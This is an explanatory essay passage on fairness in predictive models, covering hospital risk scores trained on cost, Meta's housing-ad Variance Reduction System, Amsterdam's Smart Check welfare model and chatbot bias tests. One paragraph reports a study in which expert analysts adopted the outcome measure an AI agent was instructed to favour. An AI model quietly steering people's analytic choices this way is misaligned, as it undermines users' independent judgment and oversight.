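The researchers contacted the maker only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two sides then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions. The researchers continued the collaboration without pay, hoping to get the change into a future version of the product.

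The maker began cooperating before the paper appeared, and before New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth demanding that it show the software was not discriminatory or stop using it. The maker presumably knew that publication was coming, but a company deliberately protecting a profitable prediction target would have had little reason to confirm the problem on its own data and help look for a replacement. Healthier white patients had the most to lose from the new target, because they would have given up places to sicker Black patients.

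Illness is an imperfect target too, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. Recorded conditions therefore probably understate the needs of people with poor access to care. The *Playbook* describes an organisation that wanted to find diabetics with high blood sugar. A model trained on all its patients would have counted those who had never had a blood test as healthy. The organisation instead trained the model only on people with test results, applied it to everyone, and planned to send home-testing kits to the untested patients with the highest predicted risk.

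### Passing every test on a chosen outcome

Choosing what a model predicts can matter more than choosing the fairness measure. Suppose a hospital scores 100 patients from each of two groups. In group A, 20 are seriously ill, and all of them get expensive treatment. In group B, 40 are seriously ill, but only 20 get expensive treatment. A model that perfectly predicts high costs selects 20 patients from each group for extra help.

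| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-cost patients who get extra help | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Seriously ill patients who get extra help | 20 of 20 | 20 of 40 |
| Patients not selected who are seriously ill | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

If the outcome is high cost, the model satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration. The impossibility theorems don't rule out satisfying all four at once here, because both groups have a base rate of 20 per cent. The model would also satisfy individual fairness if the hospital defined similar patients as those with similar expected costs. If the outcome is serious illness instead, the base rate is 20 per cent in group A and 40 per cent in group B, and half of the seriously ill people in group B get no extra help.

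A developer who chooses the outcome therefore also chooses the base rates, which determine how much the definitions of fairness conflict. Real models predict imperfectly and would rarely satisfy every measure, but a developer can usually satisfy any one group measure for the chosen outcome. An auditor who accepts that outcome will confirm that the model satisfies the measure. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, consider this kind of bias harder to detect than others. According to the *Playbook*, the only way to find it is for a person to state what the model should predict and compare the scores with that.

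The same researchers later worked with dozens of organisations and found that models with the wrong target were far more common than models that had the right target but performed badly for one group. Emergency departments rank patients partly by the resources they are likely to use, which vary by race and insurance even when cases are equally urgent. Clinics predict who will miss an appointment without separating people who chose not to come from those who couldn't get there. Rearrest, the outcome used in the COMPAS dispute, is a similar stand-in for reoffending.

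### Targets in 2025 and 2026

Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) write in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* that care programmes for Medicaid patients still typically rank people by predicted cost or hospital use. They object that even a good prediction of risk may not identify the people a programme can help. A comatose patient on a ventilator will be expensive to treat but cannot use a care coordinator, while someone who has just started insulin might avoid a crisis with a little support.

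Researchers compared two groups of clinics in Washington State, with 9,266 high-risk patients in total. One group kept ranking patients by their risk of emergency visits and hospital stays. The other switched to ranking them by how much the programme would probably reduce that risk, and had 92 fewer such visits per 1,000 patients per month than it would otherwise have had. The effect was similar across racial groups. The clinics were not assigned at random, and several of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that ran the programme.

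Waymark covers its costs from savings on emergency visits and hospital stays, so its target closely matches its source of income. The target may still be good, since few people want to be in hospital. But the ranking gives no weight to easing a patient's pain if that wouldn't prevent a hospital visit.

Researchers who study fairness can also adopt a questionable target without much discussion. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) considers which measures doctors, health officials and patient groups would prefer. It suggests that patient groups want equal opportunity "among those who truly need care", but the model predicts who will have ten or more medical visits in a year. Someone who needed care and couldn't get it would count as not needing it. In the hospital Obermeyer studied, Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9)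 despite being sicker.

Newer methods try to detect this problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) presents a technique for comparing possible targets and tests it on the cost case, using 1,024 patients. *RISED* (2026), an evaluation framework for medical AI, requires a check against a measure of need that is independent of both the training target and the model's inputs. If the result depends on which measure of need the hospital uses, the hospital is supposed to obtain a better measure but may keep using the model.

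Developers now also use language models to help build predictive models, but the language models do not reliably choose a suitable target on their own. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a related problem. Patients who received extra care may have stayed well because of it, so a model trained on their records can wrongly rate similar patients as low-risk, and those patients then miss out on the same help. One remedy, under suitable assumptions, is to train only on patients who did not get the extra care.

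Without a hint, none of the six older models addressed the problem in their code for the health care task, and the five newer models did so in only 2 per cent of their responses. In 40 per cent of the newer models' responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not correct it. When the prompt specified the target, the necessary assumption and the method, the models wrote suitable code 99 to 100 per cent of the time.

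Human review may not catch a badly chosen outcome measure either. Zhang and Coston cite a study by Anthropic in which 92 per cent of expert analysts selected the measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour. If many developers use the same agent, its default measure could become as common as cost became in hospital risk scores.

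## Facebook job and housing ads: a measure set by settlement

When Facebook chooses who sees an ad, it favours the people it expects to click or take another action the advertiser wants, much as hospitals chose patients by an outcome that was easy to record. An ad for a job or a flat can therefore reach mostly men, or mostly white people, even when the advertiser asked for everybody. Facebook's owner, Meta, negotiated a numerical limit on this skew with the US government.

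### How an ad for everyone reaches mostly men

An advertiser sets a budget and says who may see the ad. Meta decides which of those people do see it, by running an auction among ads each time it has a space to fill. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula by which the ads compete:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

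The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants. Meta usually also sets the bid on the advertiser's behalf.

Suppose a garage bids $1 a click to advertise a mechanic's job, and Meta predicts that 3 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women would click. If we ignore the quality score, the ad is worth 3 cents for a male user and 2 cents for a female user. If the best rival ad is worth 2.5 cents for everybody, the garage wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman, so a difference of one percentage point in predicted clicks means that only men see the ad. Real predictions differ from person to person, so the split is rarely this complete.

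Competition can skew an audience even when both sexes are equally interested. If clothes shops will pay 3.5 cents to reach women, they will outbid the garage. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), by Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, found both effects on Facebook. An ad's budget and its content each contributed significantly to the skew, even when the advertiser targeted a highly inclusive audience.

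Global Witness, a campaign group, later tested job ads in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. Facebook showed ads for mechanics mostly to men and ads for preschool teachers mostly to women.

Facebook had already tried hiding gender and race from the system. In March 2019 it settled a lawsuit by civil rights groups by creating a separate portal for job, housing and credit ads, which limited advertisers' targeting and the algorithm's use of gender and race. ProPublica then tested the portal with researchers from Northeastern University and the advocacy group Upturn, and still found biased ad delivery. Fairness through unawareness usually has this weakness because other data about a user can reveal both characteristics.

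### What the settlement measures

In June 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice sued Meta over housing ads. It alleged disparate treatment, because Meta's algorithms relied on protected characteristics, and disparate impact, because of the algorithms' results. The two sides settled at once. Meta denied any wrongdoing, paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed, and agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System.

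The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) compares two audiences for each housing ad:

- The *eligible audience* is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days.
- The *actual audience* is the part of that group who saw this ad at least once.

The comparison counts impressions, or displays of an ad, rather than people. If eligible men saw two million ads last month and eligible women saw one million, men count as two thirds of the eligible audience, even if the two groups are the same size. One argument for this is that Meta has few chances to show ads to someone who rarely uses Facebook. But a group that uses Facebook less can then receive fewer housing ads without any recorded disparity.

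Write e for a group's share of the eligible audience's impressions and d for its share of this ad's impressions. Then

variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |e − d|.

This variance is the fraction of the ad's impressions that Meta would have to move between groups to make the two distributions match, which is different from variance in ordinary statistics. Meta calculates it separately for sex, which it takes from users' profiles, and for race, which it estimates in four categories (African American, Hispanic, white and other) from surnames and postal areas.

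The parties agreed on targets in January 2023. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for May to August 2024:

| Characteristic and largest gap allowed | Share of ads that must comply | Share that did |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

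Somewhat lower targets apply to the wider set of ads with at least 300 impressions, and Meta met those too.

Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent. Its figures matched Meta's exactly, as expected, since it applied the same formula to totals that Meta supplied. It also tried Meta's method on invented data and found, among other things, that the results were sensitive to the level of confidence required before the system assigns someone a race. It ran no ads of its own, but the agreement entitled it to ask for more information, and a court could settle any dispute about access.

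The settlement's measure is closest to demographic parity. A variance of zero means that each group's share of the ad's impressions matches its share of the eligible audience, whether or not its members would click. But the tolerance is looser than the four-fifths rule. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience and women get 40 per cent of an ad's impressions, the variance is 10 per cent and the ad complies. The impact ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, and an employer's hiring test with that ratio would fail the four-fifths rule.

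Small groups have even less protection. Suppose an ad never reaches a racial group that makes up 10 per cent of the eligible audience, and the other groups receive that group's share of impressions in proportion to their size. The variance is again 10 per cent, so the ad passes. It would fail at the 5 per cent level, but the settlement allows up to 39 per cent of ads to fail at that level on race.

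### An outside test with paired ads

To meet the targets, Meta measures each ad's audience while the ad is running and raises or lowers the bid for particular users. The software that adjusts the bids doesn't receive any individual's race or sex. It uses the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user to predict which change would narrow the gap.

Imana and colleagues tested whether this works by running the same ad twice, once with the housing label, which switches the system on, and once without it. Real housing ads must carry the label, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20, with an audience drawn from North Carolina's voter records and balanced by race and sex. They repeated every pair on three audiences, for race and for sex, which gave 36 comparisons.

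The system reduced skew. Without it, the racial gap was above 10 per cent in all 18 comparisons. With it, the gap was below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15. The sex gap was below 5 per cent in 15 of 18 comparisons even without the system.

These gaps are only approximate, because the researchers had no access to Meta's figures for the eligible audience. They used the average audience of the corrected ads as their baseline instead, which is partly why the corrected ads look close to it. The raw audience figures are better evidence. Black users were 60 to 65 per cent of the audience for the hair-product ad without the system, and 43 to 44 per cent with it.

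On average, ads also reached 9.8 per cent fewer users with the correction system on, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12 per cent. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, it reached fewer people in both groups. Researchers call this levelling down, and the settlement permits it because its targets concern only each group's share of an audience.

The correction raises advertisers' costs and keeps some users from seeing the ad. If a landlord spends $20 with or without it, Meta collects the same amount, unless the higher cost eventually drives landlords elsewhere. Meta doesn't tell advertisers how the system has changed their bids or costs.

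Some of this cost was avoidable. Imana and colleagues also split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of comparisons, the split budget reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Most advertisers don't know the race of their audience, so the researchers don't present this as a finished solution, but they argue that Meta could split advertisers' budgets using its existing estimates of race.

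Meta may have had a legal reason to avoid that method. The government had just accused it of disparate treatment for classifying users by protected characteristics, and setting a separate budget for each race would openly classify them that way. Adjusting bids through a model that never receives an individual's race is easier to defend in court, even if it wastes more of the advertiser's money.

The settlement's terms leave other gaps. Because variance is calculated from impressions, an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times can have a variance of zero. The targets also count every ad equally, however many impressions it receives. Using 2024 political ads as a stand-in for housing ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that if Meta left the largest 19 per cent of ads uncorrected, as the race target permits, 79 per cent of all impressions would go uncorrected. Nobody has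 shown that Meta does this. Guidehouse's results are slight evidence against it, since ads with more than 1,000 impressions complied more often than the wider set, though 1,000 impressions is still a small campaign.

In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for Upturn based on the same research, Ebadolahi (2025) adds that the system does not account for disability, national origin or combinations such as race with sex. The Fair Housing Act covers disability and national origin.

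### Whether the duties survive in 2026

The settlement put Meta under court oversight until June 27, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Neither side appears to have announced an extension or said whether Meta still runs the system. The reviewer's last report on the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, dates from October 2024, with an update that December. Unless the parties extended the agreement, it no longer requires Meta to correct housing ads or report on them.

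Meta still has some reason to continue. The Fair Housing Act remains in force, and the government's promise not to bring related cases against Meta lasted only as long as the agreement. But the federal government is abandoning disparate-impact cases elsewhere, so it is less of a threat to Meta than it was when it sued in 2022.

### Two European rulings

Meta never announced the system for Europe. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), Meta's vice president of civil rights, reports that the company launched it for American housing ads in January 2023 and for job and credit ads that October, and planned to extend it to Canada. For certain European countries he mentions only a ban on targeting such ads by age, gender or postcode, which does not address skew that arises in delivery.

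On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch users. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a women's rights organisation, had brought the case under Dutch equal treatment law, according to their law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira. The institute said that Facebook mainly showed women ads for "typically female professions" and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, as Dotto (2025) reported in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. The finding was formally an opinion, as the legal journal MediaLaws makes clear in *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, although *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*, in the trade publication HCAMag, describes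 it as an order to change the algorithm.

France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, reached the same conclusion on October 10, 2025, after a complaint by Global Witness and two French women's organisations. It recommended that Meta show job ads without discriminating and gave it three months to report what it had done. Meta rejected the ruling in November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," a spokesperson said in the version NDTV published.

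That statement contains no reasons, but an obvious defence of the system is that it shows ads to the people most likely to be interested. On this view, fairness is close to accuracy. If 3 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women really would click on the garage's ad, Meta's predictions are calibrated for both sexes, and the auction applies one rule to everybody. The regulators looked at who was shown the ad, and by that standard the garage's result is extreme. If women made up half of the eligible audience and the ad never reached them, its variance would be 50 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent that the American settlement allows for most housing ads.

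Splitting 1,000 displays equally between men and women would bring the garage 25 clicks, while showing all of them to men would bring 30. An employer with a small budget might reasonably object to losing a sixth of its clicks.

A problem with the defence is that the auction also fails the women who *are* interested. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women are eligible to see the garage's ad, the auction shows it to all 30 men who would click and none of the 20 women who would. This is the largest possible violation of equal opportunity, even though the predictions are correct on average. A model with more information about each person would find some of those women, but it would have to learn about women's interest in mechanics' jobs from the few who see such ads. A click is also only a rough sign that someone wants a job, and an even rougher sign that they would be good at it.

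### Where Meta had a free hand

The measure itself is weak evidence for the interest argument. Meta negotiated it with a government that was suing the company, and the settlement was to lapse if they could not agree on targets. Global Witness and two European regulators, who don't share Meta's commercial stake, also judged the ads by who saw them. Meta did gain from the details, since the settlement would have been more demanding if it had counted people instead of impressions or had applied the four-fifths rule to each ad.

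Meta's interests explain more about the choices it made alone. It designed a correction that leaves advertisers and users worse off, when a simple alternative reached more people for the same money. It also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but published no targets for them. When Imana and colleagues relabelled their hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, Black users were still 55 to 60 per cent of its audience, and the gap stayed above 10 per cent. That result comes from one ad and three audiences, but technical difficulty does not easily explain it, because labelling the same ad as housing brought the gap within the limit.

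Meta's behaviour fits legal pressure better than a belief that relevance matters more for jobs than for housing, though Meta might sincerely hold that belief. It restricted targeting to settle one lawsuit and corrected delivery to settle another, and its correction was strongest for the one kind of ad that a court was supervising. Austin wrote in 2023 that Meta could not wait for a consensus on fairness before acting. Yet in Europe, where no settlement required the system, Meta disputed the French finding and did not announce that it would introduce the system there.

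The end of court oversight allows another test of this explanation. Imana and colleagues used only tools available to any advertiser, and each pair of ads cost $40 to run. Repeating the pairs now would show whether a housing label still changes who sees an ad.

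## Amsterdam's welfare check: a public developer without a profit motive

Unlike the developers discussed so far, the city of Amsterdam had no customers or investors to keep when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city chose its own fairness measure, tried the model on real applicants in 2023, and stopped using it after finding it biased by that measure.

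The city was also unusually open. When the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports requested the code and documents in 2023, officials handed them over immediately. The newsroom's *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the reporters' tests on the real data and returned the totals. The reporters had to trust those totals, though they saw no sign that anyone had altered them. MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw joined the investigation.

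### What Smart Check was meant to predict

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to the investigations department. The Smart Check model was meant to take over this first screening. It predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that covered serious mistakes as well as fraud. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

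The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. One internal document projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. People who receive benefits they are not entitled to may have to repay them.

A wrongful investigation mainly harms the applicant. Investigators can demand bank records, summon people to city hall and visit their homes unannounced, and the investigation may delay payments. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said that more than half of investigations of applications find nothing wrong, and that in those cases the city has "wrongly harassed people".

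### How the city chose its measure

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) contains a decision tree, borrowed from the University of Chicago, for choosing a fairness measure. The tree's main branch depends on whether an intervention helps or hurts people. If it hurts them, the handbook recommends comparing false positives and offers three ways to do so, each dividing the number of false positives by a different total.

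Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives all three for the city's first model, along with the share of each group it flagged.

| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flags, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
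| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrow a measure, focused on the efficiency of the predictions. Equalizing that rate across groups is the same as predictive parity, which Northpointe had used to defend COMPAS.

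The chosen measure counts the harm of a wrongful investigation, but only roughly. It treats a flag that leads to a home visit the same as one that an official dismisses at first glance. Such dismissals were possible because an enforcement officer first checked whether a flagged application really deserved investigation, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register. The measure also covers only differences between groups, so the system would still pass if the city doubled wrongful investigations in every group.

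The total it divides by matters too. If p is the share of a group whose applications are worth investigating, then

false positive share = (1 − p) × false positive rate.

The figures in the table imply that p was 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for the others. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7 per cent, the false positive rate would still have been 34 per cent for non-Dutch applicants, against 26 per cent for Dutch ones. A blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have been about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as a blameless Dutch one. This seemingly serious defect mostly disappears when few applications are worth investigating. If p were 5 per cent for one group and 8 per cent for the other, false positive shares of 10 per cent in both groups would mean false positive rates of 10.5 and 10.9 per cent.

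Missing data could also partly explain the choice. The handbook notes that the false positive share is useful when an organisation doesn't know how many of the people it left alone had made errors, as is usual for a welfare office. That is a reason to avoid the false positive rate, but the false discovery rate needs even less information, so the city's choice of the false positive share over the false discovery rate was a judgment about values.

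The city skipped one question in its own decision tree: whether the labels in the data can be trusted. It admitted to Lighthouse that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If the labels can't be trusted, the tree leads to counterfactual fairness instead of measures based on error rates. That would have required a causal model of why applicants make mistakes.

### Correcting the first model

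In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first model on applications from the previous year. It wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30 per cent more often than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14 per cent more often than women.

The analysts also tested the caseworkers by the same measure, which is rarely done. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

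To correct the model, the city used *reweighting*, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose the records contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom were worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom were. The developer can count each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, so that both add up to 50. The remaining 60 Western applicants then count as 0.83 each, and the remaining 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25. The two groups have equal base rates in the weighted data, so characteristics that merely indicate nationality are less useful for prediction.

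On the old applications, reweighting made the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and the bias against men remained. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that reweighting had widened this gap. The city said it had not considered in its own analysis whether applicants had children.

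The gap in false discovery rates grew as well. Flags on Dutch applicants had already been wrong more often than flags on non-Dutch applicants, and after reweighting the model flagged Dutch applicants on even weaker evidence. Reweighting adds no new information about applicants, but a sufficiently more accurate model could have narrowed both gaps, so Lighthouse goes too far in calling such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed.

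### Why the bias changed direction

The pilot ran in mid-2023 (June to August according to Lighthouse, April to July according to the register) and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

| Group the model wrongly flagged more often | First model, old applications | Reweighted model, old applications | Reweighted model, pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Non-Dutch | Almost no difference | Dutch |
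| By sex | Men | Men | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and a flag was hardly more likely to identify an application worth investigating.

Lighthouse attributes the excess flags to the training data. More than half of the cases in it were investigation-worthy, because they came from people whom officials had already chosen to investigate, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the wider population. A model trained on such cases tends to give the wider population scores that are too high. Raising the threshold above 0.56 would have produced fewer flags.

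The reversed bias is harder to explain, though the results for sex offer a clue. The reweighted model was biased against men on the old applications and against women in the pilot, so reweighting alone cannot have caused that reversal. Something else must have differed between the two tests, such as the applicants, the officials' judgments about who deserved investigation, or chance.

A change in the applicants could have this effect because Smart Check was not given their nationality. Reweighting could therefore balance the groups only indirectly, by changing how much the model relied on factors such as assets and addresses. Suppose the corrected model relies less on a history of many addresses, which is common among blameless non-Dutch applicants, and more on a certain pattern of savings, which is common among blameless Dutch ones. On last year's applications, it wrongly flags 10 per cent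 of each group. If the share of blameless Dutch applicants with that savings pattern doubles this year, the model will wrongly flag up to 20 per cent of them and still 10 per cent of blameless non-Dutch applicants. The unchanged model would still pass a test on last year's data. The pilot's applications were more than a year newer than those the city had used to check its correction.

The gap could also have been partly due to chance. If 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a 22 per cent gap would mean it wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men, that probability would fall to under 4 per cent. A longer pilot would have helped to distinguish drift from noise, but it would also have exposed more people to a model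 that might be discriminating against them.

### The welfare recipients' objection

The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed the model before any of these results existed. The city presented the plan in autumn 2021 and held two more meetings. In response to the council's comments, it reduced the number of variables and dropped some that could introduce bias, such as age. In March 2022 the council still wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so running an algorithm over everybody was disproportionate.

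No fairness measure in the handbook could have resolved this objection, because Smart Check could have treated every group identically and still subjected all applicants to a search for wrongdoing that few had committed. Narayanan's complaint that fairness measures distract from whether a system should exist applies here. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also thought the project could not be fixed. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

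Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed. There was "too much emotion in that group", he said, and its members feared another scandal. This explains their opposition but doesn't answer their argument. The city's own documents contained a better reply: somebody was already screening every application, the model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, and catching a mistake before payment can save an applicant from debt. Citing the 3 per cent figure against Smart Check is also a little unfair, because the model looked for serious errors of any kind. But the city's reply depended on the model outperforming caseworkers, which it didn't do in the pilot.

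The city went ahead over the council's objection. Open Research Amsterdam, a website on research in the city, says only that the council "provided valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm". Better safeguards might not have persuaded benefit recipients to accept the algorithm. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, a summary of a study of benefit recipients that uses Smart Check as an example, reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly and did not change recipients' basic rejection of AI in welfare decisions.

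The city's legislature abolished the council on a proposal dated December 12, 2023 (City of Amsterdam, *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam*, 2024), though nothing connects that decision with Smart Check. A successor body has at most twelve seats and reserves at least six for welfare clients or their representatives (City of Amsterdam, *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam*, 2025).

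### Why the city stopped, and what it does now

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the legislature that he was ending the pilot. De Koning and others had wanted perhaps another 12 months to refine the model, but could not say "definitely" that it wasn't discriminating. Groot Wassink later said that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that had shown enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

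The work went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by the time of the joint article.

In a mid-2024 draft letter to the legislature, City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink concedes that the city cannot prevent bias, because every person has some. He says that a second official checks every decision on an application, and that the city will make fines milder. He also announces a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias plays a role.

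Random checks are a good idea because they avoid the flaw in Smart Check's training data, much as a bank could avoid a similar flaw by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. They would show how often people in each group actually make mistakes, and the city could compare those rates with how often its caseworkers choose to investigate each group. The drawback is that the city would check some people who have given no cause for suspicion.

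Bodaar said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again. The Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, last updated in September 2025, lists it as out of use. The entry still includes the claim that the model can identify applications needing investigation better than staff can, which the pilot's results had contradicted.

### What interests a city has

Amsterdam chose its own fairness measure, so its interests could have influenced the choice as easily as Northpointe's could. But its most obvious interest, saving money, would have favoured a different measure. Like a profit-seeking lender, an office that wants to recover as much as possible from each investigation should use a single threshold and defend the result by how often its flags are right. On that measure the first model looked, if anything, lenient towards foreigners. The city could have used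 this result to argue that no correction for migrants was needed, but it chose a measure that its model failed.

Amsterdam measured bias by false positive share, which was 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch applicants. A harsher measure was available, since non-Dutch applicants' false positive rate was 1.7 times as high. But the city's handbook gives a reasonable justification for using the share, and doing so led to more than a token correction.

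The correction disadvantaged Dutch applicants, whom the reweighted model flagged on weaker evidence, and apparently also parents. The city gave up little, since the corrected model still seemed more accurate than its staff.

Fear of another scandal explains more of Amsterdam's choices than money does. In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to profile families receiving childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over it in 2021. A city worried about its reputation or about discrimination claims would want to count wrongful accusations and would worry most about migrants. Amsterdam did both, and did not correct the smaller bias against men. Yet officials who had sincerely learned from the scandal would have done the same. Bodaar said that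 the city wanted to "show the people in Amsterdam we do good and we do fair", which expresses both motives. A city intent only on avoiding a repeat would surely also have checked how its model treated parents, which Amsterdam did not do.

The city's decision to end the pilot is also weak evidence of its motive, because the model was both biased and ineffective. If the model had been biased but had saved €2.4 million a year, the city's choice to continue or stop would have shown whether it valued its fairness measure more than the money.

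The city halted a model for wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals too often, then went back to relying on caseworkers, who had the same two biases, and made no comparable correction. A principled commitment to equal burdens would apply to both. But an algorithm is a named project with a budget and a published bias test, and an alderman has to defend it in public, while the caseworkers' bias is spread over many individual decisions. Uncertainty about whether the model was getting worse may also have justified some extra caution.

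The Amsterdam case is therefore compatible only with a weak form of the interest argument, in which reputation counts as an interest. Almost anything a public body does to avoid harming people fits that version, so the case can't refute it. But Amsterdam is a counterexample to the claim that developers favour measures that save them money. Its officials had no revenue at stake in the choice of measure, and they chose one that counted the harm to applicants. The applicants' representatives were still dissatisfied, because they had wanted a say in whether to build the system at all.

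## Chatbots: developers who write their own bias tests

Amsterdam could compare its model's flags with what officials later found, but a chatbot's developer usually has no such record. When someone asks for career advice or an essay on immigration, nothing later shows whether the answer was right. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have therefore written their own bias tests. In the political tests, each company also uses its own model for the main grading.

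### What a conversation lacks

The group measures can be applied only when each decision is clearly favourable or unfavourable and each person's group is known. All except demographic parity also require an outcome. A chatbot's answer is rarely a yes or a no, and the developer often doesn't know the user's race or sex.

A tester can ask a chatbot questions that have a right answer, which gives an outcome to compare its replies with. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the testing of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards), describes a public benchmark of this kind. One question mentions a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful. The right answer is "unknown". The tester can count the errors and check whether they lean towards stereotypes. But a model that answers every such question correctly might still write condescendingly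 to a 78-year-old.

To test open-ended answers for bias, developers usually change one feature of a request and compare the two replies. This method resembles individual fairness and has the same weakness, because someone has to judge which differences matter. Here the company whose chatbot is being tested makes that judgment, an arrangement Dwork and her co-authors wanted to avoid.

### Changing the user's name

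OpenAI's study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) distinguishes fairness towards the user from fairness towards people a system assesses, such as job candidates. It focuses on the user, on the grounds that people may use chatbots more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's.

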